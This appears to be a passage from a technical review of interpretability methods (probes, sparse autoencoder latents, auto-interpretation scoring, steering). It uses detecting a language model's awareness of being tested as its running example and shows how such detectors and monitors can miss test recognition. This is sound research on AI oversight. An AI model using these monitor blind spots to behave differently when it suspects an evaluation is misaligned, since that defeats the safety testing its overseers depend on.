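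Carefully matched prompts remove some of these cues. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) derived a direction from 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair suggested ordinary use and the other suggested an evaluation, for example by mentioning a benchmark. According to the paper, the direction is unlikely to have captured unrelated features. It is less likely to reflect layout, but it could still represent talk about testing. Noël's results suggest that wording strongly affects the direction. With the task text held fixed, directions from the same wording but different tasks were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment). Directions from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. If each wording had isolated the same recognition of a test, these directions should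 have been much more similar.

Probes can beat text classifiers, but an advantage on one set of prompts may not carry over to another. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes predicted three aspects of what a user's request required, and on 220 requests with misleading wording they beat a word-count classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests clearly beat predictions from the words alone on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

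### Separating tests from their format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format and context separately, using the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four sets of prompts. The first two sets were the usual kind. One contained questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the other contained the opening messages of real chats from the ShareGPT collection. For the third, another language model rewrote suitable ShareGPT requests as benchmark questions, with no mention that they were tests. The fourth was meant to supply casually worded tests and consisted of opening lines from MuTual, a dataset of dialogues for testing reasoning.

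Devbunova trained linear probes on the activation at each prompt's last token. One probe's training data included only the usual contrast between benchmark questions and casual requests, while another's included all four sets, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of each set that the layer 24 probes classified as tests.

| Prompts | Intended context | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four sets |
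|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual requests from ShareGPT | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT requests in benchmark format | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |

If the four sets count equally, the usual probe is 51% accurate at detecting tests, which is about chance, and 98% accurate at detecting benchmark format.

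Length and formality are unlikely to explain the result. The benchmark questions originally had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for the chat messages, so Devbunova selected messages with a matching spread of lengths. When the casual requests were rewritten in a formal academic tone, without benchmark structure, the probe classified about 0% of them as tests, so it was responding to layout more than formality. Some early rewrites contained answers that the rewriting model had filled in by mistake. The probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed them and 94% to 95% afterwards, so the answers had lowered the measured effect. The result was nearly the same at every layer reported, from 8 to 31.

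The model may still represent that it is being tested. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use a correlated cue even when the concept's own features would allow perfect accuracy. Their proof covers probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest examples, and assumes that the cue predicts the correct label on those examples.

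A made-up example with two numbers shows why. Let *r* stand for recognition, +1 when the model recognises a test and −1 when it doesn't, and let *f* stand for format, +2 for a benchmark layout and −2 for casual text. In the usual data, tests sit at (1, 2) and ordinary requests at (−1, −2). A probe that used only *r* would always be right, with a margin of 1. But the score *r* + 2*f* has a margin of √5, or about 2.2, so margin-maximising training selects it. An ordinary request in benchmark format then scores −1 + 4 = 3, so the probe classifies it as a test. A casual test scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe misses it. These are the errors in Devbunova's table, and the probe makes them even though this model represents recognition. Subtracting the average activation for ordinary requests from the average for tests gives the same direction.

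Alternatively, the model itself may mistake formatted requests for tests, and the probe could be tracking that mistaken judgement. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* that the same model, when asked directly, also sorted Devbunova's prompts largely by format, with an AUROC of 0.491. The experiment therefore shows that the usual probe is bad at detecting where prompts come from, but it doesn't settle whether the probe detects what the model takes to be a test.

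The results from the probe trained on all four sets show that the activations contain information about more than format, since format alone could not produce them. Devbunova concludes that the probe learned the underlying concept, but the held-out prompts came from the same four sources, and a linear probe can combine several cues that are specific to a source. The rewritten requests may share the style of the model that rewrote them. The MuTual lines are shorter than the other prompts and come from dialogues, not from people asking an assistant for help.

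The MuTual lines are the weakest part of the design, and Devbunova describes them as an approximation. The opening line of a dialogue gives a model little reason to suspect a test. If the probe is meant to detect what the model recognises, the usual probe's 0% may therefore be correct, and the other probe's 100% looks suspiciously high. A more convincing experiment would train the probe on these sets and score it on casually worded tests from new sources, with clues a model could plausibly notice.

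Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as a test. Perhaps the model did not recognise them as tests. Even so, a developer could not use either probe to tell whether a model recognises this kind of safety test.

The results might differ in larger models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons. In models approaching 12 billion, that share fell to about 60%, while recall of benchmarks and reasoning about the prompt's purpose rose to about 35%. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but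 the trend gives grounds for caution about generalising from a single 8-billion-parameter model.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether probes could predict when the model would emit a particular marker in its output, a criterion closer to the model's own judgement than a record of each prompt's source. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Four directions built from contrasting sets of prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, although one of them reached 0.931 on a single benchmark. Reporting only that benchmark would have made a direction whose median was near chance look excellent.

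### Choosing a latent is also probing

Researchers often look for a sparse autoencoder's "reasoning" or "deception" latent by comparing two collections of text and picking the latent whose activity differs most between them. This amounts to training a probe that can use only one latent and learns which one to use. With thousands of candidates, some will separate the two collections by chance. Testing on new text can identify these chance matches, but not latents that respond to a cue correlated with reasoning or deception.

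Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested latents chosen in this way. They compared worked solutions and other step-by-step reasoning with general web text, in six models. For each latent they took its highest activation in each passage and calculated Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation:

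*d* = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / standard deviation

Each configuration combined a model, layer, dataset and ranking method, and the study kept the top 100 latents in each. In the 14 main configurations, the average *d* of these latents ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, a medium to large difference. Many researchers would have called them reasoning features on that evidence alone.

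Ma and colleagues required more of a genuine reasoning feature. It should be active on reasoning and much less so on other text. It should stay inactive on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore", and stay active when someone rewords the reasoning.

To check the second requirement, they found the tokens that most strongly activated each latent and inserted a few into web text, for example by putting three at the front. If the latent responds to reasoning, a stray "wait" should make little difference. In the main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates became measurably more active, counting effects as small as *d* = 0.2, and 23% to 66% showed large effects of 0.8 or more. Across all 22 configurations, 43% to 96% showed a measurable effect, but in the two older Gemma 2 models at most 8% showed a large one. Sensitivity to single words is therefore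 common, but its strength varies a lot between models.

They then examined up to 20 of the remaining latents in each configuration. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, read the passages that activated a latent and guessed what the latent responded to. It then wrote non-reasoning text that fitted the guess, and paraphrased the latent's strongest reasoning passages while trying to preserve their meaning. Non-reasoning text counted against the latent if it produced more than half the highest activation on the original passages, and a paraphrase counted against it if activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. Based on all the evidence, it classified none of the 248 latents from the main configurations as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

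### Why sparsity may favour simple cues

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. They model the activation on a reasoning passage as

*h* = *a v*₁ + *b g*

where *v*₁ is the direction of a cue that is present in every passage, such as the word "wait". The vector *g* is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, spread evenly and at random over *k* − 1 other directions. They give the autoencoder a perfect dictionary with one latent for each direction, and ask what the sparsity penalty λ does. It reduces the size of every latent's value by λ/2 and sets to zero any value smaller than that. The cue sits in one latent, so it loses little. The variation is spread thinly over many latents, and most of them disappear. The expected sum of squares that survives in them is at most

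*b*² · 2φ(*u*)/*u*, with *u* = λ√(*k* − 1) / 2*b*

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve.

For example, if *a* and *b* are both 1, λ is 0.4, and there are 100 directions of variation, the penalty shrinks the cue from 1 to 0.8. The other latents have a typical size of 0.1, and the penalty removes any smaller than 0.2. At most about 5% of the variation's sum of squares survives. With 400 directions, less than 0.01% survives.

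The theorem is about stable and variable patterns, and does not distinguish words from meanings. If a language model had one constant direction for "I am working through a problem", that direction would have the same role in the equation as the cue, and the autoencoder would keep it. The suppression follows from the assumption that reasoning has nothing constant about it apart from its cues. Ma and colleagues present their mathematical model as a simplified motivation for their experiments, and it leaves out how an autoencoder learns its dictionary. The theorem explains why an autoencoder could fail to capture reasoning, if reasoning inside the language model fits that assumption.

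### Are the criteria too strict?

The result of zero out of 248 is partly due to how hard the tests were to pass. A word like "therefore" is evidence that reasoning is under way, so a good reasoning feature might become slightly more active when the word appears. Ma and colleagues also inserted tokens in several ways and classified each latent by the strongest effect, so small effects had several chances to appear. Counting only large effects would be fairer, and would leave between 34% and 77% of the candidates in the main configurations unexplained by a few tokens.

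Searching for counterexamples is an even stricter test, because it shows that errors exist but not how common they are. The GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire missed 11% of the patients whom an interviewer diagnosed with the disorder, so someone looking for three such patients would soon find them. Those three misses would not show that the questionnaire has nothing to do with anxiety. It would help to run the same search on latents whose labels few people dispute, such as one for French text, and count how many pass. It would also help if someone other than the person who produced the counterexamples judged the results.

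Another difficulty is that a text's label may not match what the model is doing when it reads the text. A model reading someone else's worked solution isn't necessarily reasoning, and a model reading a web page may be making inferences about it. A latent for the model's own reasoning could therefore fail Ma and colleagues' tests.

The paraphrase test is harder to dismiss. It starts from the passages on which the latent was most active, so even a latent for one narrow kind of reasoning should pass. If its activity falls below 5% of the maximum when only the wording has changed, the latent was not tracking the meaning of that passage. This assumes that Gemini preserved the reasoning when it reworded the passage, which a person could check. Ma and colleagues have a strong case that picking the latents with the largest differences in activity mostly finds cues that accompany reasoning. They have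 a weaker case that none of the latents represents reasoning, and they accept that a latent might mix a cue with something deeper, or that reasoning might be spread over many latents.

### Checking a probing result

The cheapest checks can save the effort of the later ones, so they should come first:

1. Train a classifier on the text alone, using word counts, length and layout. If it does as well as the probe, the dataset can't show that the probe reads anything deeper. For a latent, also compare an ordinary probe on the same activations.
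2. Repeat the whole procedure with scrambled labels, including any choice of the best layer or latent. The result is the score to beat.
3. Hold out entire sources of prompts, and fix the cut-off before scoring them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a cut-off chosen on one dataset did not suit another.
4. Collect prompts in which the property and its strongest rival vary separately, and report every combination. An average over Devbunova's four sets would hide the fact that nearly all the errors fell in two of them.
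5. Insert the suspected cue where the property is absent, and reword examples where the property is present.
6. If the probe passes, edit the activations to find out whether the model uses what the probe reads.

A low score is harder to interpret. The researchers may have looked in the wrong place, though Belinkov notes that low scores have been taken to mean that the information is absent or that the model can't use it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, probes worked best just before the model began its reasoning, and on two of the four benchmarks their scores fell close to chance further into the reasoning. The information may also be present in a form that a linear probe can't read, because such a probe only computes a weighted sum. *Refit the Probe* (2026) checked for this after linear probes scored only 0.560 and 0.572 at two layers of a transformer.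 Probes with a hidden layer scored 0.525 and 0.517, so the restriction to linear probes did not explain the low scores. If the more flexible probes had scored higher, a control task would have been needed to rule out memorising.

The labels may also be wrong, if the model did not recognise every test. A badly placed cut-off can also produce an accuracy near 50%, and checking the AUROC would reveal this.

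A low probing score rarely shows that a model lacks a concept, but it is much stronger evidence against a particular feature's label. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning, on many casually worded prompts, that the prompt is probably a test, yet the feature labelled "being tested" is no more active than in everyday chat. Another direction may represent this recognition, but anyone who relied on the labelled feature to monitor safety tests would miss the recognition.

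## What auto-interpretation scores show

Auto-interpretation generates a description of a given latent, rather than finding a direction for a given concept as a probe does. The description's score, like a probe's AUROC, is evidence of how well the latent tracks a concept. If the description "text in which someone is being tested" scores 95%, a language model given only that description can usually pick out the passages that activate the latent. How strongly this supports the description depends on which passages researchers chose for the test.

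### From passages to a score

Researchers first collect passages where the latent is active. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text and rescales the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. The model that writes the description is given five of the 20 fragments with the strongest activation. If a latent is most active on safety benchmarks but also weakly active on every formal instruction, the model could easily describe it as "safety tests". *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reduces this risk by using 40 examples, four from each of ten bands of activation strength.

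A scoring model then applies the description to new passages. In simulation, the score is the correlation between the true activations *a* and the scorer's predictions *p* over all tokens:

*r* = Σ(*a* − mean *a*)(*p* − mean *p*) / √[Σ(*a* − mean *a*)² × Σ(*p* − mean *p*)²]

Doubling every prediction leaves *r* unchanged, so the scorer only has to get the pattern right. In detection, it decides whether each passage activates the latent, and a common score is

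balanced accuracy = ½ (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* used 50 active and 50 inactive passages per latent. In ordinary text, a latent may be active in only one passage in ten thousand, so such a test contains far too few of the inactive passages that might reveal a bad description.

### When the description is too broad

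*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an early example, a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every use of "stop" still got a high score.

For example, suppose that 2,000 passages in a million contain "stop", and that 100 of those 2,000 contain one of the two phrases and activate the latent. Researchers test descriptions on 50 active passages and 50 inactive ones. If they draw the inactive ones at random, there is about a 91% chance that none contains "stop". The table assumes that none does and that the scorer makes no mistakes.

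| Description | Accuracy with random inactive passages | Accuracy when every inactive passage contains "stop" | Share of all matching passages that activate the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of "stop" | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| "Don't stop" or "can't stop" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The broad description is wrong about 95% of the passages it matches, but it gets a perfect score when the negatives are chosen at random. The description "someone is being tested" could score just as well for a latent that is active only on multiple-choice benchmark questions, because random web text contains few tests of any kind.

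Overly broad descriptions appear to be common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal check in which language models turned descriptions into search patterns. About half of the descriptions in the subset tested were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Search patterns suit latents for particular words, so the proportion may differ for abstract labels.

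The usual remedy is to use hard negatives, inactive passages that resemble active ones. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) proposes choosing them by similarity. This fixes the "stop" example, but only because the researcher already suspects which word matters. A similarity measure that compares topics will select articles about exams and may never select a customer survey laid out like a benchmark.

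Another remedy is to have a language model write new text from the description and see whether it activates the latent. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent that Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE latents and their descriptions, described as responding to web development and programming instructions. A sentence about an HTML button, written from that description, produced an activation of 0, while one written from a more specific description, which mentioned the Dart programming language and some of its files, produced 135.54. Across six combinations of model and layer, Neuronpedia's default descriptions scored between 16 and 38 out of 100 on a measure of how well they help a model write text that activates the latent.

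He and colleagues trained their own describing model on such results. Their hard negatives were plausible descriptions that failed to activate the latent. The model scored between 27 and 58. But in training they judged each description by the highest activation that any of its texts produced, so a description could win by naming one word that triggers the latent. A description can therefore pass this kind of test and still leave out most of what activates the latent.

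### Scores that don't depend on the description

A scorer may also succeed without using the description. Chen examined Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing results for 500 randomly chosen latents in GPT-2 small. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Neuronpedia had cut active passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak was on the middle token 91.3% of the time. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the descriptions.

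Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. The 0.979 score depends on whether Chen inferred the right version. If the marks in inactive passages were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880. A rule that only counted the marks scored 0.969 regardless of where they were.

The language models may not have used either shortcut. The middle-token rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 passages per scorer, and the scorers rarely followed it on those. But a score of 0.838 can't by itself show that a description is informative if a rule that ignores descriptions scores higher.

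Chen's control gives the scorer other latents' descriptions. On passages cut at random positions, one scorer's simulated activations had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it used the right descriptions and 0.013 when it used shuffled ones. That drop is much better evidence that the descriptions carry information than the higher figure of 0.838.

### Language models with random weights

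Suppose the description really does predict the latent's activity. The latent might still reflect nothing that the language model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three versions that had learned little or nothing:

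- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which convert each token into the model's first activation;
- the model as it was before training began.

As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word never produced the same input twice. For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

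In the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance (an AUROC of 0.5). This overlap is common but not universal. The two versions differed more in the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer models also found a clear difference.

Random networks can score well because they preserve some of the structure of the text. Suppose an input is *x* = *Dz* + noise, where *z* is a mostly zero list of what the text contains and each column of *D* is the direction for one item. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix *W* gives

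*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *W* × noise

The directions have changed, but *z* has not, so an autoencoder may still be able to recover *z*. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but Heap and colleagues found similar behaviour in small random networks that also do more than that. They leave open whether random networks mainly preserve this sparse structure or add to it.

One latent in a randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model was most active on the word "small", and another on "tasks". A description that names the word is correct and deserves a high score, but that score doesn't show that the model had learned a concept of size or work. Heap and colleagues conclude that average scores can fail to show whether autoencoders find more in trained models, and they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more.

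They did find that trained and randomised models differed in how many distinct tokens activated each latent, measured by the entropy of the latent's activity across tokens. In trained models this entropy rose in later layers, while latents in randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. Only trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. A randomised model could probably have produced a "being tested" latent that is active almost entirely on the token "test".

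The study covers one family of models, one collection of text and one model to write the descriptions. Because it compares averages, it can't show whether a particular latent has an equivalent in a random network. Someone validating a "being tested" latent can check this by training an autoencoder on a randomised copy of the model and looking for a latent that separates the same passages equally well.

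### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They began with artificial data, for which they knew the true directions. They built each activation by adding together about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, then counted how many true directions closely matched a learned one.

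In the more realistic version, some directions occurred far more often than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly recovered the most common directions. In this experiment's distribution, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of occurrences, so an autoencoder can miss most of the true directions and still reconstruct much of the data.

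When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered 3 of the 3,200 even though it explained about two-thirds of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore possible even when almost none of the true directions are found. The artificial directions occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In some, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In others, they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine what activates each latent. In a "soft-frozen" version, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. For the auto-interpretation test, GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents from up to 15 strongly activating passages each, and another copy classified 50 active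 and 50 random inactive passages. Fully trained BatchTopK autoencoders scored 0.90 on average, and soft-frozen ones scored 0.88.

This comparison is less damaging than it seems. The auto-interpretation score depends on when a latent is active, and the soft-frozen version still learned its encoder. Its decoder could also change more than "near random" suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of reaching a given true feature. But a cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn up to 37 degrees from its starting point, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that was at right angles to it. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

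The frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for this score, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. A researcher could still make a random encoder look successful by picking a few good examples from those latents. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders, and recommend reporting all three baselines for every metric.

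Each baseline tests a different explanation for a high score:

| What researchers randomise | What they leave intact | What a nearly unchanged score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Which description goes with which latent | The latents and passages | The scorer isn't relying on what the description says about this latent |
| The language model's weights | The text and the autoencoder's training | The score doesn't require anything the language model learned |
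| The autoencoder's encoder | The language model | The score doesn't require learned patterns of activity |
| The autoencoder's decoder | The language model and the learning of the encoder | The score doesn't require learned directions |

A latent can have an accurate description even if it is an accident of one training run, so retraining the autoencoder from a different random start is another useful check. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked latents in GPT-2 by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. They traced the problem to a few extremely large activation values and greatly reduced it by removing the dominant direction before training.

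### When the feature should be active but isn't

In the earlier example, 5% of the passages that match the description "any use of stop" activate the latent. One could say that the description has poor precision or that the latent has poor sensitivity to the word "stop". The remedy depends on whether a natural, narrower description exists. If one does, as it does here, researchers should use it instead. If the latent fails to activate on some matching passages for no apparent reason, a better description may not exist.

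Ordinary scoring rarely reveals passages that fit the description but don't activate the latent, because they can only appear among the test's inactive passages, and random sampling seldom selects them.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for misses directly. For each latent, they showed 15 short activating examples to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it for ten similar texts. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the latent. They left out descriptions of the latents so that a bad description wouldn't lower a good latent's score.

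The test used an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents with auto-interpretation scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those were active on a fifth or fewer. Sensitivity and the auto-interpretation score had a correlation of only 0.24. Average sensitivity was lower in autoencoders with more latents.

The new texts might have been poor imitations, so people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent, along with some that had activated it, against the latent's real examples. They didn't know which kind of text they were judging. They called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that activated the latent. Poor imitation therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the failures. Some latents may still follow a pattern people didn't notice,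 such as "Tom" only after "Hello".

Some misses have a known cause, called feature absorption. An autoencoder may have one latent for words beginning with L and another for "lion". Because training rewards using few latents, the general latent may stay inactive when the specific one is active. Similarly, a "being tested" latent could stay inactive on chemistry exams if another latent represents them, and a developer who monitored only the general latent would miss those tests.

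However, the figures from Tian and colleagues probably don't apply to a latent of that kind. The researchers began with 10,000 latents and kept 2,061. They excluded rare latents and those that stopped activating on more than 10% of their examples when the examples were shortened to about 21 tokens. Recognising a test may require a whole prompt, so they could easily have excluded such a latent.

### One label for many features

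A description can also be accurate without distinguishing one latent from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed the labels that human experts had given to 722 latents from two models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. They labelled 101 latents "Plural nouns".

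McCann measures how much uncertainty remains after reading a label. If *n* latents share a label, picking out one of them takes log₂ *n* bits of information. Averaging over all *N* latents gives

remaining uncertainty = Σ (*n* / *N*) log₂ *n*

where the sum is over the different labels. With no labels, identifying one latent in 722 takes 9.50 bits. The labels leave 2.85 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely latents.

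Detection tests one latent at a time, so it can't measure whether a label distinguishes a latent from similar ones. If two latents are active on exactly the same passages and have the same label, they get the same score. McCann proposes comparing each latent with its neighbours, the latents whose activity overlaps most with its own. The scorer is given one passage that activates only the original latent and one that activates only a neighbour, and picks the one that fits the label better. A label that fits both equally well scores about 50%. For a latent labelled "being tested", the most useful neighbour might be a latent for multiple-choice layout.

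The count of 101 somewhat exaggerates the problem. Those latents are spread over two models and 18 layers, and a model may carry the same information about plural nouns from layer to layer. Many of the labels also concern singular and plural grammar, so the collection isn't a random sample of latents. But the shared label does hide real differences. According to the experts' notes, some "plural nouns" latents were active mainly in algebra or scientific writing, and others predicted particular words such as "are". McCann expects automatic labels to overlap even more, but didn't measure this.

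Researchers can also leave out the label and test whether a latent's examples belong together. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) gives a language model four passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and asks it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Success suggests that the active passages have something in common, but doesn't establish how to label it.

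### Checking latents against human annotations

Vision models offer a more direct test, because people can annotate what a picture contains. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, studied autoencoders trained on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each annotated attribute, such as a bird's striped belly, they looked for latents that were active on the same images. They scored the match with F₁, which combines precision *P* (the share of active images that have the attribute) and recall *R* (the share of images with the attribute that are active):

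F₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An autoencoder may split one attribute among several latents, so they also built small groups of latents. They started with the best single latent and kept adding the one that best covered the images the group still missed, until F₁ stopped improving. A larger dictionary is more likely to produce a good match by chance, so they subtracted the score an untrained autoencoder got from the same procedure.

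A latent could still match an attribute well because it responds to a background that often appears with that attribute. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of synthetic images that differed in one attribute, for example by changing a bird's belly from solid to striped. The latents matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. Their targeted attribute perturbation alignment score, or TAPAScore, measures how consistently this happens.

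Of the metrics evaluated, only the matching score and TAPAScore reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. The same autoencoder didn't always score highest on both. Autoencoders with more latents matched the annotations better but tended to respond worse to a changed attribute. A researcher who chose an autoencoder only by its match with the annotations could therefore end up with one whose latents respond less reliably to the attributes in their labels.

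The equivalent for text would be pairs of prompts that differ in a single clue about whether the conversation is a test. Such pairs are feasible to build but harder to annotate. People can see whether a bird's belly is striped, but they can't see whether a model has recognised a test. They can only record which clues the prompt contains, so the method could show that a latent responds to the clue, but not whether it tracks that recognition.

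### The score as a screening tool

Auto-interpretation is cheap enough to apply to every latent, which is the strongest argument for it. EleutherAI, the research group behind a widely used open-source pipeline, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Nobody could run hand-designed experiments on that many latents, but researchers can use the scores to choose a few hundred for closer study.

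Some evidence suggests that the scores work for this purpose. Of the high-scoring latents that Tian and colleagues tested, 94% were active on more than half of the new texts. Chen scored 49 latents on passages with and without the middle-token shortcut, and the two rankings were similar (rank correlation 0.732). The shortcut may therefore raise scores without greatly changing which latents score highest, though 49 latents and one scorer are too few to be sure.

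Screening latents by auto-interpretation score also rejects good candidates. Tian and colleagues inspected latents with low scores but high sensitivity and found that most looked interpretable. They attribute the low scores to noise in the automatic scoring, so a researcher searching for a "being tested" latent should not discard a candidate for a low score alone. Rewriting the description and scoring it again takes little effort, and if the new description does well against hard negatives, the original was probably badly worded.

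## What steering success shows

Probes and written descriptions can show what a feature responds to, but researchers have to change the feature to find out whether it affects what the model does. If they amplify the "being tested" feature and the model starts saying that it is being evaluated, they have shown that changing the activation along that direction can produce the behaviour. It is harder to show that the model uses the direction this way when nobody edits it.

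### How researchers edit a feature

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, and ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along it. To edit a latent, researchers change its entry in the autoencoder's list *z*, which gives a new list *z*′. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a formula for the edited activation, *h*′, that keeps the reconstruction error, *e* = *h* − (*b* + *Dz*):

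*h*′ = *b* + *Dz*′ + *e* = *h* + *D*(*z*′ − *z*)

For example, suppose one number in the activation is 10, *b* is 0, and two latents contribute 6 and 3 to it. The autoencoder reconstructs it as 9, with an error of 1. Removing the smaller latent gives 7 if researchers keep the error and 6 if they don't. In the second case, a quarter of the change comes from dropping the error.

When only one latent changes, the error-preserving edit is the same as steering with that latent's column of *D*. Setting the latent's value to zero is called zero-ablation, and setting it to its average over some reference prompts is called mean-ablation.

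### What a successful edit establishes

A successful edit supports only the narrow claim that this edit, at this strength, layer and token, changes this output on these prompts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains why broader claims need more evidence. It applies Judea Pearl's "ladder" of three kinds of causal question to a model's refusal of harmful requests.

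| Question | What the evidence can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: does the activation go with refusal? | Refusal can be predicted from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: does changing the activation change refusal? | This edit changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the edit will work on new attacks |
| Counterfactual: would this edit have changed the answer to this prompt? | It would have done so on this prompt | It would do so on other prompts |

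Researchers can run a language model on the same prompt with and without a steering edit, so they can see directly how the edit changes the model's behaviour. It is harder to check a counterfactual about the concept, such as whether the model would have behaved differently if it had not recognised that it was being tested. That would require an edit that removes the recognition and nothing else, and researchers can't be sure they have one until they have validated the feature's label.

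Joshi and colleagues describe this remaining uncertainty in terms of equivalence classes, which are sets of hypotheses that the available experiments can't distinguish. For example, a model might output "Is this a test?" because researchers amplified its recognition of tests, the topic of exams, or a general suspicion of the user. If the researchers only count such remarks, all three explanations stay in the same class, and separating them would take a different experiment.

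### A patch through a dormant pathway

An edit can even produce the predicted behaviour through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this for activation patching, in which researchers copy part of the activation from one prompt into the model's run on another. To copy the part along a direction *v* of length 1 from prompt A to prompt B, they use

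*h*_B′ = *h*_B + (*v*ᵀ*h*_A − *v*ᵀ*h*_B)*v*

Suppose a layer's activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 on tests and −1 on ordinary prompts, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every prompt, but later layers use it, and the model's output mentions being tested if this number rises above 0.5. When the model recognises a real test, that information reaches the output by a route that bypasses this layer.

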